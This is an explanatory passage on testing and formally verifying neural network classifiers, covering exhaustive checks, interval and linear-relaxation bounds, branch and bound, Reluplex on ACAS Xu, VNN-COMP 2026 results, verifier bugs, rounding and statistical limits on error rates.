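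Suppose that for some pair, the network accepts the correct sum and rejects every sum with one wrong digit. Each wrong digit then raises the total by an amount that doesn't depend on the other digits. A sum with several wrong digits has a higher total than one with a single wrong digit, so the network rejects it too. Apart from rounding errors, 12 examples are therefore enough to certify all 2,048 sums for that pair.

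This argument doesn't carry over from one pair to another. The two checks and the held-out test together covered about 302,000 of the 1,048,576 pairs at 10 bits. Most of the remaining pairs were in the training data, but the networks never had to pass a test on them. A complete check would be easy for networks this small, since it would take 12 examples per pair, or about 12.6 million. For 32-bit numbers, a complete check would take about 20,000 years at a billion examples per second.

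### Targeted searches, more data and new training runs

A targeted search helped more on the spheres than on addition. On the spheres, the network's score changes gradually with the input and errors were close to most starting points, so a search that followed the loss found them quickly. The addition inputs are strings of bits, which can't be changed gradually, so the targeted test used knowledge of the task instead. It raised the density of errors less than threefold.

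More data removed the errors in only one documented case. The squaring network had hundreds of wrong coefficients after training on a fixed set of a million points, and none after training on 50 million fresh ones. The ReLU network also trained on 50 million fresh points and still made errors. The squaring network's design suits the task because a perfect classifier only needs the sum of the squared coordinates. The ReLU network has to approximate this sum with linear pieces.

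A new training run usually removed a particular addition error, though it could introduce others. At 10 bits, whenever one network was wrong on a held-out example, the other 149 were right, so a majority vote among any three would have made no errors on the held-out set. At 12 bits, some faulty networks shared errors, so a vote among three might have failed. Voting might also be less reliable outside the held-out set, because networks that disagree on the tested pairs could still share errors on others.

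Ren and Lim tested their networks for linked rings on 1,200 points, and some made no errors. A classifier that was wrong as often as the worst 10-bit addition network, about nine times in a million, would pass such a test 99% of the time. Formulas define the two rings, so a tester can generate as many labelled points as needed. A million fresh points without an error would lower the 95% upper limit on one chosen network's error rate to 3 in a million. The tester could then search along the rings for smaller error sets, but might need many more starting points than on the spheres, because in three dimensions a small error set can be far from almost every point.

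## Proving correctness over a region by computation

Gilmer and colleagues could tell from the squaring network's coefficients whether it made any errors on the two spheres. A ReLU network has no such short formula, but it is still a fixed sequence of sums and simple functions. A *verifier* is a program that carries a whole set of inputs through this sequence at once and computes a lower bound on the margin over the set. If the bound is positive, the classifier is right at all of the infinitely many points in the set, because even one misclassified point would make the smallest margin zero or less.

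### Intervals through a small network

Suppose that every point with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1 belongs to class A. A network has the two units

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and gives class A the fixed score 3.5 and class B the score $h_1 + h_2$. Its margin is therefore $3.5 - h_1 - h_2$. *Interval propagation* replaces each number in the calculation with a range:

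1. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 4, so the margin lies between −0.5 and 3.5.

The lower bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the whole region is classified correctly, even though the smallest margin is 1.5. The bound is too low because the calculation treats the ranges of the two units as independent, when both units depend on the same inputs. $h_1$ reaches 2 only where $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only where $x_2 = -1$, so no input gives both values.

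Splitting the box at $x_2 = 0$ solves the problem. In the upper half, $x_1 + x_2$ is still at most 2, but $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The lower half gives the same bound with the units swapped, so the network classifies the whole box correctly. A split at $x_1 = 0$ would not help, because both units can still reach 2 in the right half. With $k$ equal strips across $x_2$, the bound is $1.5 - 2/k$, which approaches the true minimum as $k$ grows but never reaches it.

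### Linear relaxations

A *linear relaxation* keeps some of the information that ranges lose. If a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output is never above the straight line from 0 at $l$ to $u$ at $u$:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, this gives $h_1 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$ and $h_2 \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$. Adding these cancels $x_2$, so the sum is at most $x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 without any splitting. If a unit raises the margin instead of lowering it, the verifier uses a line below the ReLU.

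| Strips across $x_2$ | Bound from intervals | Bound from the relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Layer-by-layer bounds get looser with every nonlinear layer and with the size of the input set, as Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) note in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. Their method avoids such bounds by building the network as the difference of two parts whose outputs never fall when an input rises. Over a box of inputs, the network's output is therefore at least the first part's output at the lowest corner minus the second part's output at the highest corner.

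How tight the computed range is depends on how the function is split into two parts. For $1 - |x - 1|$ between 0 and 2, the true range is 0 to 1, but one split gives −2 to 2 and another gives −1 to 1. No split can give a shorter range than the second, because the computed range must be at least as long as the function's total rise and fall. Training brought the lengths of the computed ranges to within 0.5% of this minimum. The tests were on regression and simulated physical systems, so they don't show how well the design would work for classifiers.

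### Answering "unknown" and always deciding

A method that computes one bound and stops has to answer "unknown" when the bound is negative and it has no error to show. *Branch and bound* continues:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the box, and accept the box if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise, search the box for a point with a negative margin. If there is one, report it as an error.
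3. If the search finds nothing, split the box and repeat with each part.

Refinement with a known Lipschitz constant works the same way but with a simpler bound. The procedure eventually ends with a proof if the smallest margin is positive and the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, but it may split boxes forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

Splitting on the units avoids this. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. For each combination of these states, the network is linear, and standard methods can compute the exact minimum margin. The example has four combinations. The minimum is 3.5 with both units off and 1.5 in each of the other three cases, so the true minimum over the region is 1.5. An exact encoding gives the solver these on-off choices together with the linear equations. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, this kind of method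 always determines whether the network classifies the whole region correctly.

But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their method gives each unit one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and temporarily allows the two to be inconsistent. It then searches for an input that violates the property, repairing one inconsistency at a time. It splits on a unit, treating its active and inactive cases separately, only when the repairs don't settle whether such an input exists. Many units never need a split. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, meaning that its answers are correct and it can always reach one.

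### Networks for avoiding collisions

Katz's group tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft and outputs one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so trying every combination of active and inactive units could mean checking about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. Earlier verifiers built for neural networks had handled 10 to 20 hidden units.

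The properties cover whole regions of this five-dimensional space. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. The second property rules out only one of the five advisories, so it doesn't establish that the network chooses the right one of the other four.

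The annual verification competition still uses these networks, most recently in the round described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools (Vibecheck, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN) each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 and found errors in the other 47.

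### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams the year before. The best tools use linear relaxations inside branch and bound, and run on graphics processors. The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on five sets of problems.

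| Set of problems | Inputs covered | Proved | Error found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | Stated parts of a five-dimensional space | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve | All states of control tasks with 2 to 6 dimensions | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Boxes of sentence representations with 30 dimensions | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small changes to photographs | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Certified training | Small changes to photographs | 27 | 11 | 22 |

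The undecided cases make ordinary images seem harder than they are, because the organisers chose hard cases for both photograph sets. Before this selection, α,β-CROWN had left about 5% of 60,000 problems from the certified-training networks undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that network changed only a single pixel.

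### Balls around the evaluation points

Verification problems for photographs usually involve checking whether the network's label stays correct within a small distance of one labelled image. The share of test images for which a verifier can prove this is the network's *certified accuracy*. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition report has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% but a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. The verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images.

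A certified accuracy of 100% would still leave most of the region unchecked. If a verifier proves the classifier right within 0.01 of each of 500 evaluation points in the ring, the proofs apply to small discs that cover at most 9% of the ring. All of the discs can miss the faulty strip, so the classifier can still be wrong there even though every proof and the perfect score are correct.

In 500 dimensions, the balls cover almost nothing. The perfect classifier for Gilmer's two spheres has its boundary 0.15 from every point of the inner one, so balls around those points can have a radius of at most 0.15. Ten million balls of this radius, centred on points of the inner sphere, cover less than $10^{-400}$ of it. The whole sphere belongs to the region, unlike the space of all possible images, most of which look like noise.

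Branch and bound over the region itself leaves no such gaps, because its boxes cover the whole region. On the classifier with the strip, it would keep splitting the boxes around the strip until it found a mislabelled point.

### Testing the verifiers

When a verifier reports an error, it can supply the mislabelled point, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A reported proof usually comes with nothing so easy to check. In the competition, a false claim of proof is detected only if another tool finds an error in the same problem. Even so, Ladner and colleagues counted at least one answer as wrong, or as lacking its mislabelled point, for eight of the 13 tools. The count was 1 for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for an early version of Agate. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

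In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems in which the network should be correct at every point in a box of inputs, each with a time limit of 600 seconds. Some problems use pairs of units that compute $\text{ReLU}(s + b)$ and $\text{ReLU}(s + c)$ with $b > c$, so the first minus the second is never negative. But if $s$ is between −1 and 1, $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0$, a verifier that bounds the two units separately can only prove that the difference is at least −1.

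| Verifier | Proved | False report of an error | Undecided | Unsupported or failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues trace many of the eight false reports to numerical tolerances. Some arose when the researchers set the box to 99.9% of the largest size at which the network is still correct.

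A bug in one popular verifier, found on separate problems where the network did make errors, was more dangerous. With three classes, a point of class A can be mislabelled as B or as C, and the verifier has to rule out both. One of its routines returned only the result of the last check. If the network sometimes labelled such points B but never C, the verifier could report that the network made no errors. The developers have since fixed this.

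The correct answers are less certain for 22 of the 225 problems, which use polynomial networks. Troxell's group concluded that these 22 had no errors after a numerical search from 50 random starting points, but such a search can miss an error. α,β-CROWN proved that 16 of the 22 have no errors, and no verifier reported an error in any of the 22.

The researchers also proposed five measures of how hard a problem is:

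- the smallest margin at sampled points in the box;
- the gap between that margin and the bound from interval propagation, relative to the margin;
- the share of units that intervals can't show to be always on or always off;
- the number of clearly different slopes of the margin among the sampled points, on a logarithmic scale;
- the number of input coordinates that noticeably affect the margin.

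In the two-unit example, the relative gap is $(1.5 + 0.5)/1.5$, or about 1.3. In the 16 hardest-looking problems of an older set based on MNIST, the relative gap was at least 200,000.

A small positive sampled margin suggests that a proof will be difficult. In one series, Troxell's group moved the edge of the box toward a known point on the decision boundary. At a distance of 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all five problems within 300 seconds, but at 0.0001 it proved only one.

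### The arithmetic of the deployed network

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $16{,}777{,}216 + 1$ gives 16,777,216. A network that adds 16,777,216 to an input between 0 and 1 and then subtracts it returns 0, although in exact arithmetic it returns the input. A property proved for the exact function can therefore be false for the program that runs. The result also depends on the order of the additions, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on another machine.

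Earlier competitions accepted a reported error if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. A proof for the exact problem and an error for the slightly relaxed one could therefore both be correct, despite contradicting each other. Since 2026, the reported input must lie exactly in the stated set, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner's group calls this a compromise because the fixed software also rounds.

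A proof that the margin stays above some positive number is more robust than a proof only that it is positive. For example, if a tester can show that rounding never changes the margin by more than 0.001, a proof that the exact margin stays above 0.01 also guarantees that the program's computed margin is positive.

### A verified part and a statistical limit for the rest

If a verifier can handle only part of the region, random testing can limit the error rate on the rest. Let $p$ be the probability of the verified part. All errors lie outside it. If $n$ random points from outside are all correct, the limit from the rule of three applies there, and at 95% confidence the error rate over the whole region is at most

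$$(1 - p)\left(1 - 0.05^{1/n}\right).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 1,200 points, the limit is 0.025%, a tenth of what it would be without a verified part. To get 1,200 points from outside the verified part, the tester has to draw about 12,000. If the tester checked all 12,000 and found no errors, the rule of three would give the same limit without any proof. The proof saves the work of finding correct labels for the other 10,800.

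*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* derives a bound for points drawn from the whole region, which also allows for errors on the sample. With confidence $1 - \delta$, the true error rate exceeds the observed one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1-p) + \sqrt{(1-p)^2 + 4\delta^{1/n}p}}{2\delta^{1/n}}}.$$

For 1,200 points and 95% confidence, this bound is 3.5% with no verified part and 2.6% with $p = 0.9$. It is still 2.5% at $p = 1$, when the error rate is zero, because the derivation uses loose inequalities. For a sample with no errors, the simpler formula gives a much tighter bound.

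Both results require the tester to know $p$, which depends on the distribution of inputs. The paper leaves the details of estimating $p$ to later work. The tester can estimate it by counting how many random points fall in the verified part. If 10,800 of 12,000 do, and the tester splits the 5% chance of error equally between this estimate and the test outside that part, the limit rises from 0.025% to about 0.032%.

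The paper's theorem also assumes that the verified part is chosen independently of the evaluation set, so a tester can't use balls around the evaluation points. In high dimensions, balls around other points may not help either. On Gilmer's inner sphere, $p$ would be below $10^{-400}$, so the proofs would leave the limit practically unchanged.

### Writing down the region

A verifier needs an exact description of the region and of the right answer in each part of it. In geometric tasks, formulas supply both. Verifiers usually accept only boxes as input regions, so to check a ring-shaped region, a tester can cover it with small boxes and ignore the labels wherever a box extends outside the ring.

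Control tasks often have exact descriptions too. The cersyve problems are to determine whether a safety condition holds in every state within stated limits, and whether a system that starts in a safe state remains in one. Engineers can define "close" and "on a collision course" for aircraft in terms of distances and angles.

Natural images have no such description, because only data define the right answer. Some competition problems therefore add a second network that generates images from a few numbers and passes them to the classifier. One set of problems covers a range of sheared versions of a handwritten digit this way. A verifier can check every image the generator produces when each number stays within a given range, but it cannot check whether the generator can produce every image the classifier will be given.

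For text, safeNLP starts from sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. It generates variants of each sentence with the same meaning, turns all of them into lists of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains those lists. The verifier then checks whether every point in the box gets the sentence's label. Another rewording can fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Most points inside the box correspond to no sentence, so the count of 662 boxes with errors doesn't measure how many real sentences the networks misclassify.
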